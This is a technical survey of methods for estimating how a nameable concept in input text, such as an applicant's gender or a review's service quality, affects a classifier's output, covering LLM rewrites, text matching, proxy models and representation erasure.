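# Estimating the effects of concepts on model outputs with approximate counterfactuals

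## Concepts as treatments and model outputs as outcomes

A concept effect is the change in a model's output that comes from changing one nameable property of its input, such as the gender of a job applicant or the quality of the food in a restaurant review. Researchers estimate concept effects to explain a model's outputs and to find out whether it treats people differently for reasons that should not matter. Estimating an effect means comparing the model's output on a text with its output on the counterfactual, which is the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. The counterfactual is seldom available, so researchers use an approximate counterfactual, such as a rewritten text, a similar text from a collection, or an edited copy of the model's internal representation.

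Researchers use terms from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of treatments on outcomes, to describe what such a stand-in is supposed to approximate. The concept is the treatment, and the output of the explained model (the model under study) is the outcome.

### The effect on one text

Take the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." It is a toy example from Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a dataset of restaurant reviews that people edited one aspect at a time. The review carries 4 stars out of 5. With a friendly waiter it carries 5, and with terrible lobster 2. Now suppose that a star-rating model predicts 3.8 for the original and 4.7 for the version with the friendly waiter. The individual effect of changing service from negative to positive, on this review and for this model, is 4.7 − 3.8 = +0.9. In general, for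 a model f, a text x and a concept C that changes from value c to value c′:

individual effect = f(x with C = c′) − f(x)

Defining a concept's effect requires stating both values being compared. Deleting the waiter from the review changes service from negative to unmentioned, which is a different treatment from making the waiter friendly. The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point about aspirin, whose effect is undefined until someone specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative.

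The two terms in the formula are potential outcomes. In medicine, a patient has one potential outcome with the treatment and one without it, but a doctor only ever observes one of them, so the effect on an individual patient generally can't be determined. Anyone with access to the model f can run it on as many texts as they like, which is why Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat the step from input to output as a known mechanism. The difficulty is obtaining the counterfactual text. Given the right one, the individual effect is the difference between the model's outputs on the two texts.

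Research on "counterfactual explanations" uses the word "counterfactual" in a different sense. It starts from a desired output and searches for a small change to the input that would produce it. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with causal inference, using an example from hiring. Someone doing causal inference asks whether race affects the probability of an interview, while a rejected applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that adding Python and AI to the résumé would have led to an invitation. The smallest edit that moves the lobster review to 5 stars might change the waiter, the decor or both, and it would give no estimate of how much service matters. The rest of this report uses "counterfactual" in the causal inference sense, where the researcher chooses the change and measures the outcome.

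### Structural causal models and the three steps

Many reviews with a friendly waiter are possible, so "the text that would have existed" needs a definition. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives one by means of a structural causal model. Such a model consists of background variables, which it leaves unexplained, and a set of equations that compute every other variable from its causes and the background variables. Once the background variables have values, everything else follows. Goyal and colleagues wrote a model of this kind for images, and Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, carried it over to documents:

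(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_X)

The first line produces the concepts from noise, and the second produces the text X from the concepts and further noise. "Noise" covers everything the concepts don't determine. For the lobster review, that includes who wrote it, how terse the writer is, and what else happened that evening. The notation do(C = c′) stands for an intervention that replaces whatever normally determines C with the constant c′ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

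Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what actually happened.
2. Action: set the concept to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same noise.

In an invented population of job applicants, years of experience follow W = 6 + 2G + ε, where G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and ε is noise with mean zero. A model scores each application text by adding 0.05 for each year of experience and 0.02 if the text presents the applicant as a man. One applicant is a woman with 9 years of experience, so her score is 0.45. The abduction step solves 9 = 6 + ε, which gives ε = 3. The action step sets G to 1. The prediction step then computes W = 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, and the score becomes 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57. The individual effect is +0.12.

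Without abduction, we could compare her application with those of men in general, who average 8 years of experience and a score of 0.42. This comparison suggests an effect of −0.03, which has the wrong sign, and including more men would not correct it. Her 9 years of experience reflect an unusually high ε, which affects her score but averages out across the men. Calculating an individual effect therefore requires the same noise in both scores.

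The literature calls this quantity the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. Abraham and colleagues define it, for a state of affairs u that led to the text x, as

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

The expectation E is needed because the same state of affairs could still produce more than one text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) remove this randomness in *LIBERTy*. They generate texts with a large language model that forms part of a structural causal model they specified. They run the language model at temperature zero, which is meant to make the same prompt yield the same text every time, and they reuse the same author persona and narrative template for a text and its counterfactual. They report that with ordinary random sampling, changing one concept value in the prompt often produces an entirely new story.

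### Why averages are easier

The average effect is the mean change over a population of texts:

average effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Goyal and colleagues introduced the name causal concept effect (CaCE) for the average treatment effect when the treatment is a concept and the outcome is a classifier's output.

This formula can be computed from two unrelated sets of texts, provided each set has the distribution it would have under the intervention. The texts don't need to be paired because, as *Causal Inference* points out, a difference of averages equals the average of the differences. In the invented example, nothing influences gender, so the men's applications have the same distribution that all applications would have if every applicant were a man. The men average 0.42 and the women 0.30, which gives the correct difference of 0.12. The same men's applications gave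 −0.03 for the single applicant above.

Randomised experiments can measure the average effect of a drug without observing any patient in both conditions. But as Pearl notes, no experiment can measure what fraction of the patients who recovered with treatment would not have recovered without it, since that would mean testing the same patient twice.

### Confounders and mediators

Texts collected without controlling how concepts vary rarely have the right distribution. Restaurants with rude waiters may also have careless kitchens, so that reviews that complain about service also complain about food. Comparing these reviews with ones that praise the service would then attribute part of the effect of food to service. If bad management causes both problems, it is a confounder, a variable that influences both the concept and other features of the text that affect the output. Feder and colleagues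 describe a similar problem in political commentary. A liberal columnist who writes about a conservative politician chooses harsher adjectives, so a sentiment classifier may appear to respond to the politician when it responds only to the adjectives, or the other way round.

An experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows how correlation can mislead. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. When they recoloured the bars and changed nothing else, its outputs stayed the same, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0.

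The concept does not affect confounders, so a counterfactual must leave them unchanged. A mediator is a variable through which the concept exerts part of its effect, such as experience in the job example. Whether it should change depends on which effect we want to estimate. The total effect includes the change in the mediator. To find the direct effect of gender, we set G to 1 but hold experience at the 9 years the applicant has as a woman, which gives a score of 0.47 and an effect of +0.02. Keeping G at 0 and setting experience to 11 years gives the indirect effect of +0.10. These effects add up to the total of +0.12 because the example is linear. In a nonlinear system, the direct effect can depend on the value at which we hold the mediator.

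This choice is easy to overlook because researchers use the name CaCE for both kinds of effect. In the two-line model above, a single equation generates all the concepts, and an intervention changes one while the others stay fixed, which yields a direct effect with respect to the other concepts. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that such an isolated change may be impossible, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. Toker and colleagues give each concept its own equation and let a change to one affect others through the graph, which yields a total effect. In their dataset of CV statements, gender influences the hiring label only through mediators such as education and work experience, so the counterfactual for a woman's statement may describe a man with a different education.

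Whether to estimate the direct or the total effect depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a screening model reacts to signs of gender as such needs the direct effect. Someone who wants to know how the model's scores would shift if gender had been different, along with everything gender brings about, needs the total effect. An estimate of one is not evidence that an estimate of the other is wrong, and a benchmark built on total effects will penalise a method that changes only the gender.

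### Treatment versions

A review can express a concept value, such as a friendly waiter, in many ways, and the model may respond differently to each. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a heart transplant that Zeus might survive if Asclepios operates but not if Hygieia does. The effect of a transplant on Zeus is then undefined until someone specifies the surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the potential outcome as Y(a, k), the outcome under treatment a in version k. If every version of a treatment leads to the same outcome, a condition they call treatment variation irrelevance, one can drop the k. They add that this condition may hold for one outcome and fail for another. Similarly, the wording used to express a concept may matter for one explained model but not for another.

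The condition is doubtful for gender, for example. A researcher can turn a man's job application into a woman's by swapping the pronouns, changing the first name or adding a women's college. The first name is also a clue to age and ethnicity, and the college gives information about education. A model's score could depend strongly on the name and not at all on the pronouns. Removing a concept is no simpler. Feder and colleagues suspect that a classifier could still identify the politician an article is about after the name is deleted. "The effect of gender on the score" is therefore ambiguous, and more data would not resolve the ambiguity.

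One remedy is to report the effect of a particular version, such as replacing a first name from one list with a first name from another. The other is to average over versions, which VanderWeele and Hernan defend for patients who must decide whether to have surgery but cannot choose the surgeon. The average depends on how often each version occurs. For an audit of a hiring model, the natural choice seems to be the mix of signals that real applicants give, which differs from the mix in a template with a fixed list of names.

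Abraham and colleagues had two separate edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and an editing goal, which gives some evidence on how much wording matters. Human judges rated all of these texts. Where both edits received a clear majority rating, most pairs differed by at most one star, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the variation has no major impact. That seems right for averages over many reviews. It is less reassuring for a single review, since changing the service from negative to positive raises the rating by an average of 0.98 stars in the same data.

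### Signed and unsigned averages

Suppose that changing the applicant's gender from female to male raises a model's score by 0.4 on two applications, perhaps for engineering jobs, and lowers it by 0.4 on two others, perhaps for nursing jobs. The average effect is (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 4 = 0, while the average magnitude is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.4. The average effect correctly indicates that men as a group would not gain, but it is very misleading as a measure of whether the model uses gender.

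The textbook's example of such a population is Zeus's extended family. Of 20 relatives, a transplant kills 6 who would otherwise have lived and saves 6 who would otherwise have died. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant and ten if no one did, so the average effect is zero even though the treatment changes the outcome for 12 of them. Statisticians therefore distinguish the hypothesis of no average effect from the "sharp" hypothesis of no effect on anybody.

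Taking absolute values keeps opposite effects from cancelling only if it is done before averaging over texts. Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute causal concept effect", but they average first, so the effect over the four applications is still 0. Feder and colleagues' version of CaCE also averages first, then adds up the absolute changes over the output classes. If the average class probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the result is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, but opposite shifts on different texts have already cancelled. Toker and colleagues use both orders. They rank concepts by importance after averaging over texts, and they measure a model's sensitivity to a concept from the absolute effects on single texts. A concept could therefore come last in the ranking and still have a high sensitivity score.

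The unsigned average has two drawbacks. It is computed from individual effects, so the two texts in each pair must share the same noise, and it cannot be computed from two unrelated sets of texts. It also accumulates error, because positive and negative errors do not cancel. Suppose a model's score does not depend on gender at all, but careless rewriting moves the score up or down by 0.1 at random. Over many texts, the signed average stays close to 0, while the unsigned average is 0.1, all of it due to the rewriting.

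## Approximate counterfactuals made by rewriting or matching texts

Researchers who lack the counterfactual text can approximate it by rewriting the original or by finding a similar text. Rewriting once meant paying people to edit each text, but a large language model can now do it from a prompt. Finding a similar text, which statisticians call matching, means searching a collection for one that already has the desired concept value and otherwise resembles the original. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) develops both approaches and offers a proof that they rank concepts correctly.

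### From a causal graph to a prompt

An instruction such as "make the waiter friendly" doesn't specify what else may change. Gat and colleagues decide this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. They use the graph to pick a set of concepts that satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion. No concept in the set may be an effect of the treatment, and holding the set fixed must block every path from the treatment to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Such paths create correlation that isn't part of the treatment's effect. The prompt then gives the treatment's new value and lists the concepts that must stay the same.

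In their worked example, a classifier predicts a patient's disease from a message to a doctor describing a severe cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste. A second disease causes the sore throat, but a bad cough can cause it too, which makes the sore throat a mediator. Estimating the cough's effect requires keeping the loss of taste fixed, because the two symptoms share a cause. To estimate the total effect, they ask the language model GPT-4 to weaken the cough, keep the loss of taste, and take into account that a cough can affect the throat. To estimate the direct effect, they ask it to keep the sore throat as well.

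Holding the mediator fixed when estimating a total effect leaves out the indirect effect, such as the cough's effect through the throat. For the invented job applicant, this mistake gives an estimate of +0.02 when the total effect is +0.12. If the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs, the estimate could have the wrong sign. It is also a mistake to hold fixed a common effect of several concepts. A review's star rating depends on both food and service, so a prompt that asks for a friendly waiter and an unchanged 4-star rating would push the language model to describe the lobster as worse.

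When a mediator is allowed to vary, it is unclear how much it should vary. Given the same prompt twice, GPT-4 left the sore throat almost unchanged in one rewrite and reduced it to a slight soreness in the other. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not reproduce the real probability of a sore throat given a weak cough, and suggest reweighting the rewritten texts by that probability.

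That would help with the average effect but not with the effect for one patient. Suppose that 30% of patients have the second disease, which always causes a sore throat, and that a severe cough causes a sore throat half the time while a weak cough never does. If every patient had a weak cough, 30% would have a sore throat. Among patients with a severe cough, 65% have a sore throat (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). This patient has both symptoms, and 46% of patients with both (0.30 / 0.65) have the second disease and would still have a sore throat if their cough were weak. The right weight for this patient is therefore 46%, and finding it requires the abduction step.

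A language model may have no way to infer what the mediator should become. In one of the simulated nurse interviews by Toker and colleagues, changing the nurse from a man to a woman also changes the nurse's department from psychiatry to intensive care, because their equations make department depend on gender. A model could not infer this change from the interview.

Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on their CV statements. The first gave only the requested change, the second also held all other concepts fixed, the third held only the confounders fixed, and the fourth held the confounders fixed and named the mediators without fixing them. They call the fourth prompt the best, but the second had a smaller error in their results (0.54 against 0.57), even though they were measuring total effects. Perhaps changing a mediator in the wrong way adds more error than leaving it unchanged.

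### Matching step by step

Rewriting is much slower than matching. Gat and colleagues needed about 245 seconds to estimate effects for 100 texts by rewriting with ChatGPT, and 0.27 seconds by matching. Matching starts with a candidate set of only texts that already have the target value. If the target for the lobster review is a friendly waiter, the candidates are reviews that praise the service, so someone must have already labelled the collection for service.

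The simplest method for choosing among the candidates is Approx, which Abraham and colleagues introduced as a baseline. It uses classifiers to predict the original review's food, ambiance and noise labels, then randomly picks a candidate with the same three labels. "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" would qualify for the lobster review. If the explained model predicts 4.6 stars for the pizza review and 3.8 for the original, the estimated effect of service is +0.8.

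Exact matches soon run out as the number of concepts grows. Four restaurant concepts with three values each have 81 combinations. The seven concepts in the nurse interviews have 3,456, but Toker and colleagues set aside only about 500 texts for the explanation methods. They therefore accept one mismatch when no exact match exists. They also propose ConVecs, which always finds a match because it compares the classifiers' probabilities for all the concepts and picks the most similar candidate. Both methods try to match every other concept, including mediators, so they are better suited to estimating direct effects. Estimating a total effect calls for matching on the confounders but not the mediators.

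Another option is to compare whole texts. An encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, processes the original and every candidate. The method then selects the candidate with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

An off-the-shelf encoder measures general similarity, which may not be the kind that matching requires. A review that describes terrible lobster, excellent decor and a friendly waiter is closer in wording to the original than the pizza review is, but using it as the match would mix the effect of food into the estimate.

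Propensity matching, common in medical statistics, matches texts by their predicted probability of having the target value. It seems poorly suited to text. If a text mentions a friendly waiter, a classifier will predict positive service with near certainty, so almost all candidates have a probability near 1 and the original has one near 0. In the restaurant experiments of Gat and colleagues, propensity matching did slightly worse than choosing a candidate at random.

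Even a text that matches exactly on all concepts was written by another diner in another style. Gat and colleagues point out that these style differences do not bias the average effect as long as style is unrelated to the concepts, but that the individual effect is defined for two texts in the same style. The +0.8 above therefore combines the effect of service with the difference between two writers.

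One remedy is to average over the K best matches:

estimated effect = (1/K) · [f(match 1) + … + f(match K)] − f(x)

With rewriting, one generates K versions of the same text instead. If the stand-ins' errors are independent, with mean b and variance σ², the expected squared error of the averaged estimate is b² + σ²/K. Averaging therefore reduces only the random part, σ²/K. With matching, a larger K can also increase b, because later matches resemble the original less. For the matching method that Gat and colleagues designed, the error fell until K was around 20, then rose, and by about 100 it was back at the level of a single match. Averaging also blends different versions of the treatment, weighted by how often they occur in the collection or in the language model's rewrites.

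### Training an encoder to find better matches

Gat and colleagues train an encoder for matching and use ChatGPT only during training. For each training text and each concept they want to change, they assemble four sets. In the lobster review, the change is from negative to positive service.

| Set | Example | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | Only the service |
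| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | The service, the wording and the author |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | The decor is gone and the service is still bad |
| Misspecified matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | Food, ambiance and noise all differ |

ChatGPT writes both sets of counterfactuals. Concept classifiers sort real reviews into the two sets of matches and also remove rewrites in which ChatGPT changed a concept that should have stayed the same.

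Training uses a contrastive loss, which is small when the original is closer to the texts in one set (the positive set) than to those in another (the negative set):

loss = −log [P / (P + N)]

P is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the positive set, N is the same sum over the negative set, s is a text's cosine similarity to the original, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. If the positive set has one text with a similarity of 0.8 and the negative set has one with 0.7, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The full objective adds six such losses, one for each pair of sets, so that the encoder learns to rank the four sets in the order of the table. Misspecified counterfactuals rank above misspecified matches because they at least share the original's style and syntax.

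The training data includes misspecified counterfactuals because they are nearly identical to the original text and so are easy to mistake for good matches. An encoder trained without them ranked such near-copies above valid matches, and its estimates got worse when Gat and colleagues added near-copies to the candidates. When the candidates were ordinary reviews, though, leaving out any one of the four sets made almost no difference. Real collections contain few near-copies, so much of this scheme helps only when someone adds edited texts to the candidate set.

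### Predicting the effect without a second text

Researchers can also predict the model's output under the change without producing or finding a text. The S-learner, which Abraham and colleagues adapted from statistics, fits a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the concept labels alone. For a new review, classifiers supply the labels, and the researcher switches the service label from negative to positive. The estimated effect is the difference between the regression's predictions before and after the switch.

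Two reviews with the same labels get the same estimate, no matter how much their wording differs. Anything the labels leave out, such as the length of a review, can bias the estimate if it correlates with the concept.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, make use of the whole text. Their causal proxy model is a second network that starts as a copy of the explained model and undergoes training with two goals. On an ordinary text, it should reproduce the explained model's output. On a text followed by a special symbol that stands for, say, "service becomes positive", it should produce the output that the explained model gives on an approximate counterfactual. After training, the original text and the symbol are enough:

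estimated effect = proxy(x with symbol) − f(x)

A second version doesn't use the symbol. Instead, as the proxy processes the original review, Wu and colleagues overwrite a small part of its internal state with the same part from when it processes any review that is positive about service. In the proxy for BERT, a widely used language model, this part consists of 192 numbers in one layer. Because the proxy gets no other information about the change, it has to learn to store what matters about service there.

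Training the proxy still requires approximate counterfactuals. Wu and colleagues used either 19,684 pairs that included human edits or 74,574 pairs of existing reviews matched on their concept labels. When one original is paired with several matches, predicting their average output minimises the proxy's loss, so the proxy in effect learns the top-K average in advance. Any systematic error in the pairs carries over to the proxy. Training on human edits gave more accurate estimates than training on matched reviews. Each explained model also needs its own proxy, whereas a rewritten text can be reused for any number of models.

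### The order-faithfulness theorem

Gat and colleagues argue that approximate counterfactuals have a guarantee that other explanation methods lack. They call a method order-faithful if its expected score for one concept change is higher than for another exactly when the true average effect is higher. The scores can be on any scale. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every process that might have generated the texts. They also prove that, for any method that uses only the observed texts, the model's outputs on them and the treatment labels, a small change to the process, together with a suitable model, can make the ranking wrong.

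The proof of the first part rests on a definition. A text counts as an approximate counterfactual only if

f(approximate counterfactual) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The errors then average out, so the expected estimate equals the average effect and the ranking must be right. This is valid, but it follows directly from the definition. A user still needs to find out whether GPT-4's rewrites or the matches found by Approx have a mean error of zero, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

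Whether the condition holds also depends on the model being explained. If a language model makes every text it rewrites slightly more formal, this causes a systematic error for a classifier that scores formal texts higher, but no error for one whose output isn't affected by formality. The same rewrites can be used for different models, but evidence that they work for one model doesn't necessarily apply to another.

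Estimates can rank concepts correctly even if their mean errors are not zero. If the estimates for two concept changes have mean errors b₁ and b₂, the expected gap between them is the true gap plus b₁ − b₂. An error common to all rewrites therefore cancels, but an error specific to one concept remains and can change the ranking. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 for experience and 0.02 for gender. If errors in the gender rewrites add 0.04 to the score, gender's estimated effect is 0.06, and gender wrongly ranks above experience.

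For the second part, Gat and colleagues add a hidden variable that determines the first concept, and add two terms to the model's output that cancel on all observed texts. Intervening on the concept doesn't change the hidden variable, so the terms no longer cancel and the ranking of the effects flips. (With the signs as printed, the first effect would grow instead; swapping them fixes the proof.) But the modified model has direct access to the hidden variable, which no ordinary text classifier has.

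An extreme version of the political commentary example leads to the same conclusion without this device. If harsh adjectives appear in every article about a conservative politician and in no others, a classifier that responds only to the politician and one that responds only to the adjectives could give identical outputs on the whole collection. Any method that relies on those outputs must explain both classifiers in the same way. Yet changing the politician affects only the first classifier, so running both on an article with a new politician and the old adjectives would tell them apart.

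Matching would fail here too, because the collection has no harsh article about a liberal politician. Once the encoder or the concept classifiers are in place, matching uses only observed texts, labels and outputs, so the second part of the theorem applies to it. Gat and colleagues count it among the approximate-counterfactual methods, to which the first part applies. Both parts can apply only because matching stops satisfying the definition when suitable candidates are missing.

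### Rewrites that merely fit the new condition

Rewriting can produce the missing article if the language model keeps the adjectives. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues argue in *CoBe*, a benchmark for counterfactual text editing, that language models often produce a text that merely correlates with the new condition.

They explain the difference with a classic example from philosophy. A text reports that Oswald, acting alone, shot Kennedy, and that Kennedy died. If Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would have lived. But if we are told that Kennedy died and that Oswald did not shoot him, we conclude that someone else did. We reach the first answer by keeping the background fixed and following the consequences of the change. We reach the second by revising the background to get a story that usually goes with the new facts.

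In one test, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules surgery. Raghavan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. In the rewritten text, the bone was intact and the patient had inflamed soft tissue. Inflamed soft tissue is a more typical reason for physiotherapy, but the fracture came before the recommendation, so the rewrite should have kept it. If a researcher used this rewrite to estimate how the recommendation affects a model's output, the estimate would also include the effect of removing the fracture.

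The benchmark has 2,377 short scenarios. Three leading models available in April 2026 (GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) produced valid edits 53.94% of the time on average, and a common error was changing events that the intervention could not have affected. The true success rate is probably higher, because the language model that graded the answers was stricter than human experts. In a check of 100 answers, it disagreed with the majority of three experts on 23, and in 21 of those it rejected an edit that the experts accepted.

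The prompts in this benchmark also did not list what to keep. An explicit instruction to preserve the fracture would presumably have prevented the surgeon error, which is the reason for deriving prompts from a causal graph. But such a prompt covers only the concepts in the graph, and a language model can still change other details to suit the new condition. These changes tend to follow correlations in ordinary text, so they are part of the systematic error b, and averaging over more rewrites will not remove them.

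## Approximate counterfactuals made by editing the model's representation

Researchers with access to a model's internals can approximate a counterfactual without writing or finding a second text. A text classifier usually has two parts. An encoder such as BERT turns the text into a representation (768 numbers in BERT's base version), and a smaller classifier turns the representation into an output. A researcher can change the representation directly and rerun only the second part. This avoids the risk that a language model rewriting the text will change details it should have kept, but the researcher has to work out which change to the representation corresponds to a change in the concept.

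### Erasing a concept

Many of these methods erase the concept, which means removing the information about it from the representation and preserving the rest. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, say gender, from the representation x. It computes a weighted sum w · x and compares it with a threshold.
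2. Subtract the part of x that lies along w, which leaves x − (w · x)w/‖w‖². The weighted sum is now zero for every text.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common value.

They tested erasure on embeddings of single words associated with men or women. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

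Removing that many directions is unnecessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a concept linearly guarded if, for any convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores the representation. They prove that this holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. This is because a linear score's average over a group equals its value at the group's average representation, so if men and women have the same average representation, every linear score has the same average for both. For a concept with two values, removing one direction, the difference between the two averages, is therefore enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection guards gender about as well as 35 rounds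 of INLP and changes the rest of the representation less.

Many edits make the averages equal, including replacing every representation with zeros. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the overall average, W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

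Removing more than necessary from a representation can distort conclusions about the model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time to see where the model relies on it. The effect was largest at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17. They note that when hundreds of dimensions are removed, it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of the concept.

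Linear guarding can also leave information about the concept in the representation. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues add that gender may be guarded across a whole collection of biographies but still be predictable among the nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't prevent a linear score from ranking one group above the other. Suppose every man scores 0, while nine women in ten score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a man 90% of the time.

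Feder and colleagues retrain the encoder instead of projecting its output. Their CausaLM method takes a copy of BERT and continues its original training tasks, such as predicting hidden words, with two added terms:

loss = L(original tasks) + L(control concept) − λ · L(treated concept)

Each L is the loss on a prediction task, and λ sets the weight of the last term. Because of the minus sign, training changes the encoder so that an attached classifier can no longer detect the treated concept, even as the classifier keeps learning to detect it. The goal is an encoder that gives the same representation to two texts that differ only in the treated concept. For example, to measure the effect of adjectives in political commentary, the encoder should stop representing the adjectives but still represent the politician, who is the control concept. The estimated effect on a text is the difference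 between the outputs with the original and retrained encoders.

INLP and LEACE have no control term, so they remove whatever correlates with the concept in the data, which may include part of a confounder. Feder and colleagues argue that this makes INLP prone to overestimating effects. Adversarial training, which they use, may not fully remove a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier tests in which a concept seemed to be gone, but newly trained classifiers of the same design as the adversary could often still find it.

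CausaLM also compares two different models, because it removes the concept from the encoder before training on the task. A result from Belrose and colleagues suggests that this matters. They erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured how unequally a classifier recognised the occupations of men and women. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the original classifier, but only to 0.158 with a classifier refitted to the erased representations. A refitted classifier can learn to rely on the remaining information, and its outputs reflect a model trained without the concept, so explaining an existing model requires keeping that model's classifier.

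### Why an absent concept is not another value

Erasure estimates the effect of removing a concept, not of changing its value. Feder and colleagues explicitly distinguish their method, which measures the effect of a concept's existence in a text, from CaCE, which measures the effect of changing a concept's value, for instance from blond to black hair in a picture.

For many concepts, it is unclear what kind of text the erased representation corresponds to. Suppose the average man's application has the value 1 along the gender direction, the average woman's has −1, and nothing else correlates with gender. LEACE moves every application to the overall average along this direction. If half the applicants are men, the average is 0, and both groups move by 1. If 90% are men, the average is 0.8, so a typical man's application moves by only 0.2 and a typical woman's by 1.8. The estimated effect of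 gender would then be much larger for a woman's score than for a man's, only because few women applied.

Erasing a concept with three or more values also hides which value matters. A classifier might treat texts about Asian American and white people alike and texts about Black people differently, but erasing race gives only one effect per text, which doesn't compare any two groups. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that a language model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text won't necessarily produce harmless text, and might even produce toxic text more often.

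Some restaurant reviews don't mention the service. These reviews have their own average representation, and erasing the concept of service from another review's representation isn't guaranteed to move it there. To estimate the effect of leaving out the service, it is more direct to treat "unmentioned" as a third value of the concept and move the representation to that value.

### Deriving the counterfactual representation

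*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) erases the old value of the concept Z from the representation x and then fills in a new value z. The result, called a counterfactual representation (CFR), resembles the representation of a text in which Z has the value z.

The first step is to split x into two parts. The covariance matrix Cov(X, Z) has one column for each value of the concept:

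column for value j = P(Z = j) · (m_j − m)

where m_j is the average representation of texts with value j, and m is the overall average. These columns span the space of differences between the groups' averages, which has k − 1 dimensions for a concept with k values. Let x∥ be the orthogonal projection of x onto this space, and let x⊥ be the remainder. For a binary concept in BERT, x∥ has 1 dimension and x⊥ has 767. Since x∥ contains all the differences between the averages, x⊥ has the same average in every group and therefore carries no linear information about the concept.

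The second step keeps x⊥ as it is. The third replaces x∥ with a prediction. Among texts that really have the value z, a linear regression learns to predict x∥ from x⊥ by choosing a matrix W(z) and a vector b(z) that minimise

sum over texts with Z = z of ‖x∥ − W(z)x⊥ − b(z)‖²

with a small penalty on large weights. The result is

CFR of x for value z = (x⊥, W(z)x⊥ + b(z))

The regression takes account of what else is in the text. In practice, x∥ and x⊥ are correlated within each group, so texts with different content get different new values of x∥. If they were uncorrelated, W(z) would be zero and every text would get the average x∥ of its new group.

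A two-dimensional example shows the calculation. Suppose x⊥ and x∥ are single numbers, and the fitted lines are

Z = 1: x∥ = 0.2x⊥ + 1

Z = 0: x∥ = 0.2x⊥ − 1

A text with Z = 1 has x⊥ = 2 and x∥ = 1.7. Changing it to Z = 0 keeps x⊥ at 2 and replaces x∥ with 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6, so the CFR is (2, −0.6). If the explained model's output is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x∥)), the output falls from 0.85 to 0.35.

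LEACE also keeps x⊥ and predicts x∥ from it by least squares, but it fits the regression to all texts, while the CFR uses only texts that have the desired value. An affine edit that guards the concept cannot use x∥, so this prediction brings the edited representation as close as possible to the original. If the two groups in the example are equally large, the regression line for all texts is x∥ = 0.2x⊥, so erasure moves the text to (2, 0.4), where the output is 0.60.

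Once the representations are available, the method needs only concept labels and one regression for each value. The same CFRs work for any classifier that uses the same encoder, although a new encoder requires new regressions. The method can also produce CFRs for changes that would be hard to write as text.

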